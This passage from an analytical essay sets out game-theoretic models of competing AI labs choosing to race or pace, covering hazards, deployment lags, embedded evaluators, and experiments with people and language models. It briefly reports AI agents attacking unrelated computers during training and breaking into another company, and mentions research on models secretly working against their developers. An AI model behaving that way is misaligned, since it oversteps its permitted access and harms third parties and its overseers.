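Fudenberg and Koh prove the result for a broad class of profit functions, including cases where labs earn different amounts, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Labs that start together at the threshold can pace permanently in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if pacing together is worth at least as much to each of them as racing together, at every level of capability they will reach. A harsher threat would not make pacing sustainable in more cases, because a lab can always guarantee itself the value of racing.

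The labs must also begin early enough. If the frontier is already ahead of safety, they have to pause until safety catches up, and in the meantime they face the hazard while their profit doesn't grow. In the example, waiting is worth more than racing only if the frontier is less than about 0.06 ahead. Two labs racing from the threshold would pass that point after 0.12 units of time, or about six weeks if one unit is a year. Beyond it, both would rather race forever than return to safety.

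### What holds in every equilibrium

The three regimes mainly assume Markov strategies, which depend only on current capabilities and the current safety threshold. Labs that also respond to past actions could use more elaborate threats and rewards, so Fudenberg and Koh also look for results that hold in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

When the hazard is low and labs are impatient enough, racing is the only outcome, whatever threats they make. With the example's profit figures, "impatient enough" means the discount rate and the effective hazard add up to more than 5. This result doesn't apply at a discount rate of 3. Permanent pacing is still impossible there if the hazard is below 0.5, but some other kind of slowdown may be possible.

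At high hazards, they show that a lab can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing. Its rival may then take the lead, but a disaster would end the leader's profits too, so the leader has its own reason to return to safety. This protects the lab that paused. The leader can count on similar protection if it pauses later, which makes its position more valuable and gives it more to lose in a disaster. Repeating the argument raises the guarantee further. If the guarantee exceeds the value of racing, perpetual racing cannot be an equilibrium. The guarantee also puts an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date.

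The proof requires safety to advance at more than half the labs' top speed, so it does not cover the example. With g set to 0.9, the paper's formula shows that the guarantee beats racing only when the hazard is above about 14, whereas the upper cutoff is 0.2. When the hazard is between these values, racing in every situation fails as a strategy because a lab with a lead would slow down. The guarantee doesn't settle whether two level labs, neither of which can hold back the frontier alone, might still race.

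The most profitable form of cooperation is not always the safest. If labs are patient enough that a lab's discounted profit rises while it races, even after allowing for the hazard, they can take turns, with one racing while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a suitable schedule gives both labs more profit than pacing does. The lab whose turn it is runs ahead of safety, so the labs take on danger that pacing would have avoided. They keep to the schedule because any departure starts a race, just as they would with pacing.

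### Can two labs be safer than one?

The comparison here sets Fudenberg and Koh's two labs against a monopolist. They don't make this comparison themselves, but the calculation uses a single-lab problem that they solve as a step in their proofs.

Suppose lab A's rival stands still. A's progress then raises its profit at the full rate of 2, because the rival makes no progress to offset it. Pacing avoids the hazard but reduces A's growth by (1 − g)α = 1. At a constant hazard of 0.9, A gets 0.526 by racing and 0.500 by pacing, so it races, with a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time. Two labs with the same technology and knowledge face no danger in the pacing equilibrium.

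| Constant hazard | One lab, rival standing still | Two labs under a common rule | Two competing labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Races | Race | Race |
| 0.5 to 1 | Races | Pace | Race or pace |
| Above 1 | Paces | Pace | Can pace |

In the middle row, the threat of a race makes the competing labs safer than the monopolist. Each lab knows that if it speeds up, its rival will too, so it expects to gain only the growth that remains when both advance. It therefore makes the same comparison as two labs choosing a common speed. In *Racing to Ruin*, where labs cannot restart, a lab that has stopped cannot threaten to race, and competing labs go at least as far as the monopolist.

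The racing equilibrium also exists in the middle row, where labs in it advance the frontier exactly as fast as the monopolist would and run the same 59% risk. So with a constant hazard between 0.5 and 1, competition either leaves the danger unchanged or removes it.

If the hazard rises with distance, competition can also make things worse. In the illustration with the leader at 0.20, a lab on the threshold with a motionless rival would get 0.500 by pacing and 0.472 by racing. The monopolist would pace, while two labs facing the same hazard might race. The monopolist is more cautious than under a constant hazard because its profit grows quickly while it races, so more of its potential gain lies far in the future, when the frontier would be furthest ahead and the hazard highest.

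For hazards that rise in proportion to distance, a monopolist starts pacing when the effective hazard, still measured for two racing labs, reaches about 0.79 instead of 1. Two labs may be safer than one between 0.5 and 0.79, and more dangerous between 0.79 and 1. In both ranges, the outcome depends on what the labs expect of each other.

### Models that labs keep to themselves

So far, each lab has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each lab keeps a new model internal for a fixed period, called the deployment lag. Rivals learn of the model only when the lab deploys it, which is also when it starts to affect profits and create danger.

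The lag lets a lab race in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot close once both go at full speed. A lab considering this has to weigh the lead against the danger of the race that follows.

With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a lag L, secret racing is worth

0.417 − 0.072 · exp(−2.4L)

for each unit of profit when the models reach the market. With no lag this is 0.345, the value of an ordinary race. As L grows, it approaches 0.417, the value of racing against a lab that never responds. It reaches 0.400, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.61. With a longer lag, each lab would rather cheat, and pacing collapses. The table gives the longest lag at which labs can still pace for several hazards.

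| Constant hazard | Value of racing together | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.334 | 1.50 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | Any |

If a unit of time is a year, labs facing a hazard of 0.6 could keep a slower pace only if they learned of each other's models within about a month. At a hazard of 0.9, they could do so with a delay of up to about seven months. At 1 or above, they can keep the slower pace however long the delay, because a lab would not want to outrun safety even if its rival never found out.

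Labs can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a lab to track its unreleased models. They name Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organisation that tests frontier AI, as an example. Amodei has proposed giving such evaluators the kind of access employees have. At a hazard of 0.9, labs cannot sustain pacing if they keep models internal for nine months, but they could if evaluators reported each model's capabilities after three months.

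An evaluator shortens the lag only if its findings reach the rival, not just the lab's own board. The rival needs to know how capable the model is but not how the lab built it, so the evaluator could keep the lab's methods confidential. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection could backfire when labs doubted each other's rationality. Here they have no such doubts, and a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. But it doesn't guarantee that the labs will pace, because both labs racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag.

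Inside access matters because outsiders can see little. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. The article compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not ban underground nuclear tests because countries could not detect them from a distance.

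The assumption that danger begins only at deployment is doubtful. The New Indian Express also reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task during a training run. If models are dangerous before deployment, a lab that races in secret exposes its rival to a risk the rival can't see. The racing lab also has less reason to race in secret, because it faces the danger before it earns anything from its lead. Evaluators would then help detect the danger as well as keep labs honest.

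### Getting from racing to pacing

Labs could keep racing even when pacing is possible. Fudenberg and Koh identify the range in which pacing and racing are both equilibria, but their model does not determine which one labs will reach. Labs that have raced for years may expect more racing.

One lab could try slowing down to see whether its rival follows, and go back to racing if it doesn't. How much it risks depends on how fast the rival notices. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and two level labs on the threshold are racing when one slows to the speed of safety. If the rival notices after 0.01 units of time, the lab loses about 1% of its value if the trial fails, and the trial is worthwhile if the rival has more than about a 7% chance of following. If the rival takes 0.05 to notice, that chance must be more than about 39%. If it takes more than about 0.09, it gains a lead it would rather keep, so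 it races on even if it would have paced with an equal. These figures, which are not in the paper, suggest that fast monitoring could help labs escape a race as well as avoid one.

If the trial is too risky, the labs have to change course together. Countries facing a shared environmental disaster can be in a similar position, and Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* considers circumstances in which they need to coordinate to avoid catastrophe. An agreement between labs in the middle range would not need penalties, because it would only have to convince each lab that the other was about to slow down. But the labs would have to discuss how fast they develop their products, which competition law may forbid. Amodei's proposal includes an antitrust waiver for this reason.

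### Would labs carry out the threat?

A permanent race would hurt both labs, so after a small violation they would have good reason to forgive it and return to the slower pace. The threat of a permanent race may not deter a lab that expects forgiveness. Economists call this the renegotiation problem.

With perfect monitoring, labs do not need such a harsh threat. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh use for their three regimes, a lab that falls behind races until it has caught up. If the leader has gained only a little, the leader waits, and both labs then resume pacing. Speeding up is still pointless, because the rival immediately speeds up too, which puts both in danger without giving either a lead. The labs can therefore forgive small violations without encouraging more.

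A deployment lag makes forgiveness riskier because a lab that has raced in secret already has a lead when its rival finds out. For that case, Fudenberg and Koh rely on the threat of a permanent race and do not examine whether a milder response would be enough.

After a longer violation, the labs may not want to renegotiate. In the example, once the frontier is more than about 0.06 ahead of safety, two labs that are level with each other prefer racing to waiting, so neither would propose returning to the slower pace. This makes the threat more believable but mistakes more harmful. In the model, labs never misread each other's progress, but a faulty evaluation could make one lab believe that the other had sped up. If the error took more than about six weeks to correct, it could start a race that neither lab would then want to end.

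### Safety progress that labs cannot buy

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the labs do, so a lab can make itself safer only by slowing down. Real labs, however, employ safety researchers and decide how much computing power to give them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make the division between speed and safety the central choice in their model, and Gan describes the trade-off between compute and safety as a familiar mechanism in work on AI competition.

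Their formulas suggest how much labs might pay for faster safety progress. Labs that pace can grow only as fast as safety allows. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the value of pacing from 0.400 to 0.417, so each lab would pay up to about 4% of its value for the improvement. Labs that race under a constant hazard have already moved ahead of safety, and the value of racing does not depend on g. They would pay nothing unless they expected the improvement to help them start pacing.

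Pacing labs would probably still spend too little on safety research. Both benefit from a higher threshold whoever pays for the research, so each would prefer the other to pay. They might also use the threat of a race to enforce contributions, but each would then have to verify how much its rival spent and whether the research had worked, which are harder to observe than a model's capability. Publicly funded safety research would avoid this problem, and by lowering both cutoffs it could make pacing possible for labs that would otherwise only race.

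## Which assumptions decide the answer?

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that labs are safe as soon as they stop, whereas *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that labs that pause stay in danger until safety research catches up. Whether competing labs ever stop can depend on which assumption is closer to the truth. The answer also depends on whether a second lab adds danger, how labs value each other's success, whether they agree about the hazard, and what they lose in a disaster.

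### Danger that continues after labs stop

Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a technology that stays dangerous once it exists. The hazard rises as the frontier advances and stays at the level it has reached even if every lab stops. This would fit AI systems that could escape control or be stolen at any time after training.

A lab that stops in safety has an income worth π/r. If the hazard λ continues, the income could end at any moment, so it is worth only π/(r + λ). Suppose the lab continues for a short time dt before stopping. It collects π·dt in the meantime, but it loses the same amount because its later income is delayed and a disaster might come first. Two effects remain. Profit grows by the fraction g·dt, and the permanent hazard rises by λ′·dt, where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard increases as the lab advances. The net gain from continuing is

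(g − λ′/(r + λ)) · π/(r + λ) · dt.

The lab now stops when profit growth falls to λ′/(r + λ) rather than to λ, so only growth in the hazard restrains the lab. A severe but constant hazard gives it no reason to stop, because stopping would not reduce the hazard.

Changing whether the danger continues after the lab stops can reverse the effect of extra danger. A single lab with profit growth of 0.3, a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard of 0.2·exp(0.4t) happens to stop at time 1.01 under either rule. Adding a constant 0.2 to the hazard raises its starting value to 0.4. If the danger ends when the lab stops, the lab then never starts, because profit grows at only 0.3. If the danger continues, the lab keeps going until 3.76. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as having nothing left to lose, because a lab already facing a high risk has a less valuable future to protect. Doubling the hazard at every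 level would still make the lab stop sooner, because it also doubles how fast the hazard rises.

Patience also matters under the new rule. If the discount rate were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the lab with the original hazard would stop at 2.75 rather than 1.01, because it would care less about the danger it leaves for later.

Competition can remove the stopping point. In Fudenberg and Koh's score contest, two labs compete for shares of a market, and when they are level, progress raises a lab's profit at a rate of 0.8. With the same hazard and a discount rate of 0.1, λ′/(r + λ) equals 0.4·λ/(0.1 + λ), which is always below 0.4 and therefore below 0.8, so there is no frozen-rival threshold. A monopolist still stops, because its profit growth falls towards 0.3 as it runs out of market share to win.

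| | Danger ends when labs stop | Danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist stops at | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Frozen-rival threshold | 3.5 | None |

The right-hand column applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to their example and does not appear in their paper. With perfect monitoring, the frozen-rival threshold is only an upper limit on the frontier, so its absence does not by itself prove that the labs race forever. In this example they do, because neither lab gains by stopping first. If one stopped, its rival would advance at least another 2.2 before stopping, leaving the first lab with at most a tenth of the market, and the hazard would rise anyway.

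The monopolist's restraint achieves little here. After it stops at 3.0, the hazard stays at about 0.66, so a disaster occurs after another 1.5 units of time on average and is certain eventually. By time 6, the chance of disaster is 96% with the monopolist and 99% with two racing labs. Stopping makes a large difference only if the hazard later falls, for instance because safety research makes existing systems less dangerous.

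### Danger from the lab in second place

In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard depends only on the leading lab. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that if a second lab near the frontier also added to the hazard, a lab that stopped would make continuing safer for its rival, which might therefore race for longer.

Their online appendix does prove an upper limit for a related case, where the hazard depends on how many labs are still developing. The frontier can't pass the point where profit growth when the labs are level equals the hazard created by one lab alone. As before, a lone lab would stop at that point, so either lab can stop and count on the other to follow.

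In the score contest, this could raise the limit from 3.5 to 5.2 if two active labs together create the original hazard of 0.2·exp(0.4t) and one alone creates half of it. If one lab stops at 4, for example, the hazard falls from 0.99 to 0.50. That is below the 0.8 growth rate of its rival's profit, so the rival continues to about 4.65. It would have stopped immediately if the hazard had stayed at 0.99.

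But this change also gives each lab a new reason to stop first. In the original model, when two labs are level, one that stops reduces the danger only if its rival follows. With the change, it halves the danger at once, even if the rival continues. The higher limit therefore doesn't show that labs would go further, and Fudenberg and Koh don't work out which effect is stronger.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

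Each side in a prisoner's dilemma wants to race whatever the other does, whereas in a coordination game it wants to race only if the other does. Several recent models differ on which game describes AI development, mainly because they use different assumptions about what a side achieves by holding back.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The equations apply equally to labs. One of the two sides is certain to reach AGI first. The side that does gets A, and the other gets B. If only one side is careful, its chance of being first is x, which is below one half. If either side accelerates, both lose c because of the extra risk.

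Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. In each pair of numbers, the first is the payoff to the side choosing the row and the second is the payoff to its rival.

| | Cost 1: rival careful | Cost 1: rival accelerates | Cost 3: rival careful | Cost 3: rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

With a cost of 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 3, it is a coordination game, because a side whose rival is careful gets 6 by being careful and only 5 by accelerating. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

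(0.5 − x) · (A − B) > c,

and a coordination game if c is larger. The left side is what a side expects to gain by accelerating alone, which is 2 in the example.

In this model, being careful is never the best response to an accelerating rival, however large c is. Once one side accelerates, both face the full harm, so the other adds no danger by accelerating too and improves its chance of winning. The title therefore describes only one of the report's two cases. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate c, so they cannot say which case applies today.

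Critics of the prisoner's-dilemma label reach a similar conclusion with a game in which a lab that pauses builds nothing. If both pause, no new AI arrives and each gets 0. Suppose a lab values its own victory at 10, its rival's at −10 and a disaster at −90. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The next table shows two probabilities that the winner's AI causes a disaster.

| | 5% risk: rival pauses | 5% risk: rival builds | 20% risk: rival pauses | 20% risk: rival builds |
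|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 5 | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| Builds | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

At a 5% risk of disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 20% it is a coordination game. The boundary is 10%, or 10/(10 + 90), the risk at which building alone has an expected value of zero. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as victory is good, the boundary would be 1%.

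How much a lab fears its rival's victory doesn't affect this boundary, because the rival can't win if neither builds, but it does affect whether racing is a dilemma. If a rival's victory were worth 0 instead of −10, each lab would expect 0.25 from a race at 5% risk, slightly more than from a joint pause, so both would rather race. People outside the labs might not agree.

### When pausing is the best response to a racing rival

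The critics' game assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser also completes its system and that system is equally dangerous, joining a race raises the total risk. If each system carries a 20% risk, the two together carry a 36% risk. Against a rival that builds, a lab then gets −32.4 by building and −26 by pausing, so it pauses whatever its rival does.

In this version, a rival's victory matters a great deal. Building is worthwhile when the risk per system is below the threshold shown in the table. Victory is still worth 10 and disaster −90.

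| Value of a rival's victory | Building while the rival pauses | Building while the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.3% |
| −10 | 10% | 11.1% |
| −50 | 10% | 43% |

If a rival's victory is worth −50, labs face a coordination game at any risk between 10% and 43%, and a race can continue because each expects the other to race. If it is worth −10, that range almost disappears, and above 11.1% both labs pause without having to trust each other. If it is worth 0 and the risk is between 5.3% and 10%, each lab wants to build only if the other doesn't, which is a game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they assume that a second accelerating side adds no risk.

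*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes another way pausing can be the best choice. The paper examines when a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields, would be in a country's own interest. In its model, a side that pauses makes its system completely safe but may still finish first. If a racing side wins, there is a 15% risk of disaster. Pausing against a racing rival lowers the overall risk because the safer side might win.

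They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and call the loss from a disaster C. Suppose the two sides are equally capable, a rival's safe victory is worth 0, and luck has only a modest effect (σ = 0.1 in their formula). A side that races against a pausing rival then wins 82% of the time. The table gives one side's payoffs, calculated from their equations.

| Cost of disaster, C | Both pause | Races alone | Pauses alone | Both race | Result |
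|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Coordination game |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing is always better |

The boundaries lie at costs of about 1.6 and 8.9. If a rival's safe victory were worth 0.5 instead of 0, they would fall to about 0.3 and 3.9. A country that could accept its rival's success would therefore need much less fear of disaster to make it pause. The boundaries also fall when luck matters more, because racing then does less to improve a side's chances. In the equations, σ measures only luck because somebody always wins, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

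They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not whether any government values C at 1 or at 10. They accept that competition still dominates international politics.

### What visibility adds to these games

All three models begin with two sides that each choose once, at the same time, so neither can respond to the other. If one side moved first and the other could see its choice, that would solve the coordination game but not the prisoner's dilemma.

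Repeated choices can change this. Abraham and colleagues also consider a game in which the sides choose again each round until AGI arrives. If either side accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Ignoring profits earned along the way, both can stay careful if c exceeds (0.5 − x)·(A − B) multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With a cost of 1 and a gain of 2, this holds whenever that chance is below 50%. A side that accelerates has only one round before its rival responds, and it probably won't reach AGI in that time.

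A round is in effect the time a side needs to notice its rival's choice and react. Faster monitoring shortens the round and so makes careful development easier to sustain, even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Profits from intermediate systems also make it easier to sustain if both sides earn more by being careful together than by accelerating together, but harder if a side earns a lot by accelerating alone.

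### Labs that disagree about the hazard

These models also assume that both sides make the same estimate of the danger. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both leave differing beliefs to future work. Leaders of real labs have publicly given different estimates, and some prefer not to give a number.

In the critics' game, suppose lab A thinks the risk is 5%, lab B thinks it is 20%, and each knows what the other thinks. A builds regardless of what B does. B would pause if A paused, but it knows that A will build. Given that, B's payoff is −18 if it builds and −26 if it pauses, so it builds too and enters a race that it believes has a 20% chance of disaster. B can see everything A does, but this only confirms that A is building.

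The same thing happens when labs can respond to each other immediately. The following example uses the assumptions of *Racing to Ruin*, except that the labs disagree about the hazard and neither persuades the other. Profit growth is 0.3 for both, and each lab's progress lowers the other's profit at a rate of 0.05. The pessimist believes the hazard is 0.2·exp(0.4t), and the optimist believes it is half as large.

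If both labs shared the pessimist's estimate, they would stop at 1.01. But if only the pessimist stopped there, the optimist would continue to 2.75, where its own estimate of the hazard reaches 0.3. The pessimist would face the same danger as before and also lose customers, so it keeps going even though it thinks both labs should stop.

The optimist stops at 2.29 rather than 2.75 because it knows the pessimist will stop as soon as it does, and by its own estimate it would not benefit from both labs going further. If the pessimist is right about the hazard, the chance of disaster by then is 53%, compared with 22% if both labs had shared the pessimist's view. Perfect monitoring lets the pessimist stop immediately after the optimist, but it does not make the optimist stop at the pessimist's preferred point.

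Experience would settle the disagreement slowly. The labs had a 78% chance of reaching 1.01 without a disaster by the pessimist's estimate and an 88% chance by the optimist's, so getting there safely is only 1.13 times as likely if the optimist is right. It may also encourage further development whether or not the optimist is right, because labs that suffer a disaster do not survive to revise their estimates.

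Sharing evidence would help more than watching each other's training runs. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with the same prior probabilities cannot have common knowledge that their estimates differ. If rational labs openly acknowledge that they disagree and keep disagreeing, they must therefore have started from different assumptions, and they might need to agree in advance on tests that would change their minds. Adding labs makes the problem worse if their risk estimates vary, because the lowest estimate is then more likely to be too low.

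### Labs that are not alike

Fudenberg and Koh give both labs the same profit function. If one lab gains more from progress than the other, it can push the frontier further, just as an optimist can. Suppose both labs agree that the hazard is 0.2·exp(0.4t), but progress raises one lab's profit at a rate of 0.5 and the other's at 0.3. The table shows how far they go, with the same loss of 0.05 from a rival's progress.

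| | Stops at | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious lab, idle rival | 1.01 | 22% |
| Both labs competing | 2.03 | 46% |
| Eager lab, idle rival | 2.29 | 53% |

The comparison with a monopolist now depends on which lab is the monopolist. Competition more than doubles the risk if the alternative is the cautious lab alone. It slightly lowers the risk if the alternative is the eager lab alone, because the eager lab can stop its rival's progress by stopping first. Identical labs never stop before a monopolist would, but in this example that result does not hold for an eager monopolist.

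A lead in capability can also make one lab pause while the other races. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal labs with a disaster cost of 2 face a coordination game. If one has a lead of 0.2, it pauses whatever the other does, because it will probably win anyway. The lab that is behind races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This creates a 5.7% risk of disaster, which the leader can foresee but can't prevent by pausing. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion.

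### What a lab loses in a disaster

In *Racing to Ruin*, a disaster reduces every lab's profit to zero and costs it nothing more. A company's shareholders may lose no more than their investment, but the people who run the company could lose their lives and families too. If they take this into account, the lab stops sooner. Write V for the lab's value, π/r, and M for the additional loss. The lab continues only while

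λ < g · V/(V + M).

The lab with profit growth of 0.3 accepts a 22% chance of disaster when M is zero. If M equals a quarter of the lab's initial value, the lab stops at 0.53, with an 11% chance of disaster. If M equals half of that value, it never starts. Two labs with identical profits and the same additional loss would lower their frozen-rival threshold in the same way, because each could still rely on the other to stop when it did.

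Such a large effect from a modest loss suggests that the 22% figure applies better to a lab that values only money than to one whose leaders want to survive. But leaders may want things from AI besides profit, such as fame, influence or a cure for a disease they expect to die from. These motives would raise the gain from continuing and could cancel the effect of M.

Having more to lose also restrains a lab only if holding back makes the lab safer, and in Tan's model it does not. If the danger continues after development ends, stopping only keeps it from increasing further. In the score contest with continuing danger, the frontier would still have no upper limit even if each lab stood to lose an additional amount equal to its entire initial value.

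## Do experiments and the labs' conduct fit the models?

The models describe what rational labs would do, which may differ from what people do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 340 paid volunteers play out such a race online. Each ran an imaginary company and competed against one other volunteer.

In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe step and an unsafe one. A safe step moved a player forward by 1, while an unsafe step moved them forward by 1.5 and immediately earned the player more points. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the points.

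A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had taken unsafe steps half the time faced a 30% risk.

After each round, players saw each other's last step, position, earnings and accumulated risk. All had received the same instructions and passed a comprehension test. The game therefore came close to complete information, with a detection lag of one round.

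### Predicted and actual choices

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted behaviour by comparing four strategies. A player could always be safe, always be unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival's last step, or start unsafe and then copy. At 10% and 60%, in the only equilibrium outcome, both players take unsafe steps throughout. At 90%, both start safe and copy each other, so neither ever takes an unsafe step.

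| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both are always safe | Expected points each if both are always unsafe | Predicted unsafe steps | Actual unsafe steps (from round 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 0% | 56% |

People took fewer risks than predicted at 10% and 60%, and far more at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected players to take fewer risks at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and its higher rate of risk-taking is hard to interpret because 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% at 60%. Once they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

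The prediction for 90% depends on limiting players to four strategies. Against a rival who starts safe and then copies the other player, a player could take four safe steps and then switch to unsafe ones for good. That player would stay half a step ahead and expect about 64 points instead of 59. This calculation, which is not in the paper, means that even fully rational players might not stay safe at 90%. The mismatch is therefore stronger evidence against the four-strategy model than against game theory in general.

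The rival's last step was the best predictor of a player's choice. The odds of an unsafe step were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe step as after a safe one. A player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe after a safe step would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one. This fits the idea behind pacing, in which labs match each other's restraint as well as speed. It doesn't prove that players were reacting to the last step, though, because what happened earlier in a race affects both players' later choices.

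The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both players chose safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant in one of the two fullest statistical models and not significant in the other. After their own unsafe step, however, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

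Every player had a rival and could see what that rival had done. The experiment had no group that played alone and no group whose players could not see their rivals' moves, so it cannot show how much competition increased the danger or how much openness reduced it.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano took unsafe steps 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, 56% for people and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. People also differed more from one another, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

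Claude Opus 5 took the unsafe step almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its overall rate was 33%, so if it played equally often at each risk level, it must also have rarely taken the unsafe step at 60%. The table shows that two players who wanted the highest combined score would also take the unsafe step at 10% and avoid it at 60% and 90%. But the model may have responded only to the size of the risk stated in its instructions.

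The share of unsafe steps rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when Pham and colleagues' instructions described a company's head as willing to take risks rather than cautious. It is unclear how well the models understood the race. The main comprehension test covered a different, much smaller model, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

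Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano's unsafe rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. These results don't fairly test Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' claim that more labs make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

### A setback for the winner alone

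In both studies, only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback. The loser keeps every point earned along the way, however recklessly either player behaved. Losing therefore protects a player from the setback, which it would not do in a shared disaster.

The refuge explains the prediction for 90%. A player who starts safe and then copies a rival who always takes unsafe steps falls half a step behind and stays there. The player never wins, so never risks a setback, and can expect 16.6 points. Drawing level by always taking unsafe steps would bring only 6.8.

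Suppose that the leader's setback also destroyed the other player's earnings, and that two level players shared one risk instead of facing separate ones. Trailing would then be worth only 1.7 points, while racing while level would still be worth 6.8. Among the four strategies, both players racing would become an equilibrium even at 90%. Neither study tested this version, although it is much closer to the problem the labs would face.

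### What the labs have said

The labs' own conduct involves real stakes, but several motives could explain the same decision. Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos that they would support a pause if everyone paused. That statement fits both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma, because labs in either would welcome a pause that bound everyone. We could tell the two apart only if a lab's rivals stopped first and it then had to decide whether to follow.

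In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition fits *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where a lab can delay frontier development for a while if it has a lead, but not if it is level with its rival. But a company that simply found the old pledge too burdensome would also have dropped it.

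In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The pressure they describe fits models in which labs would slow down together but not alone. But employees do not set their companies' strategy, and they may care more than shareholders do about their own survival. The signatories also asked only for the means to slow down later, and did not ask their employers to slow down now.

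Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei called for a slower pace in September and Altman joined him. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis and Elon Musk also voiced support. In their model, such statements could matter a great deal if racing and pacing are both equilibria. But such statements are easy to make, and labs may want common rules for other reasons, such as keeping out new competitors.

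### Evaluators and the White House Accord

The news agency ANI reported in September that Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. This is the clearest example in 2026 of one lab following another, though the promise concerned openness rather than a slower pace.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI has since signed with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training.

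Reciprocity is only one possible reason for these agreements. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and California sued OpenAI in the same week that ITPro reported the agreements. OpenAI also linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. Competition for staff may have contributed too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that other companies then become much more interested in the practice. Labs could therefore copy each other's safety measures to attract staff, even if they felt no shared danger.

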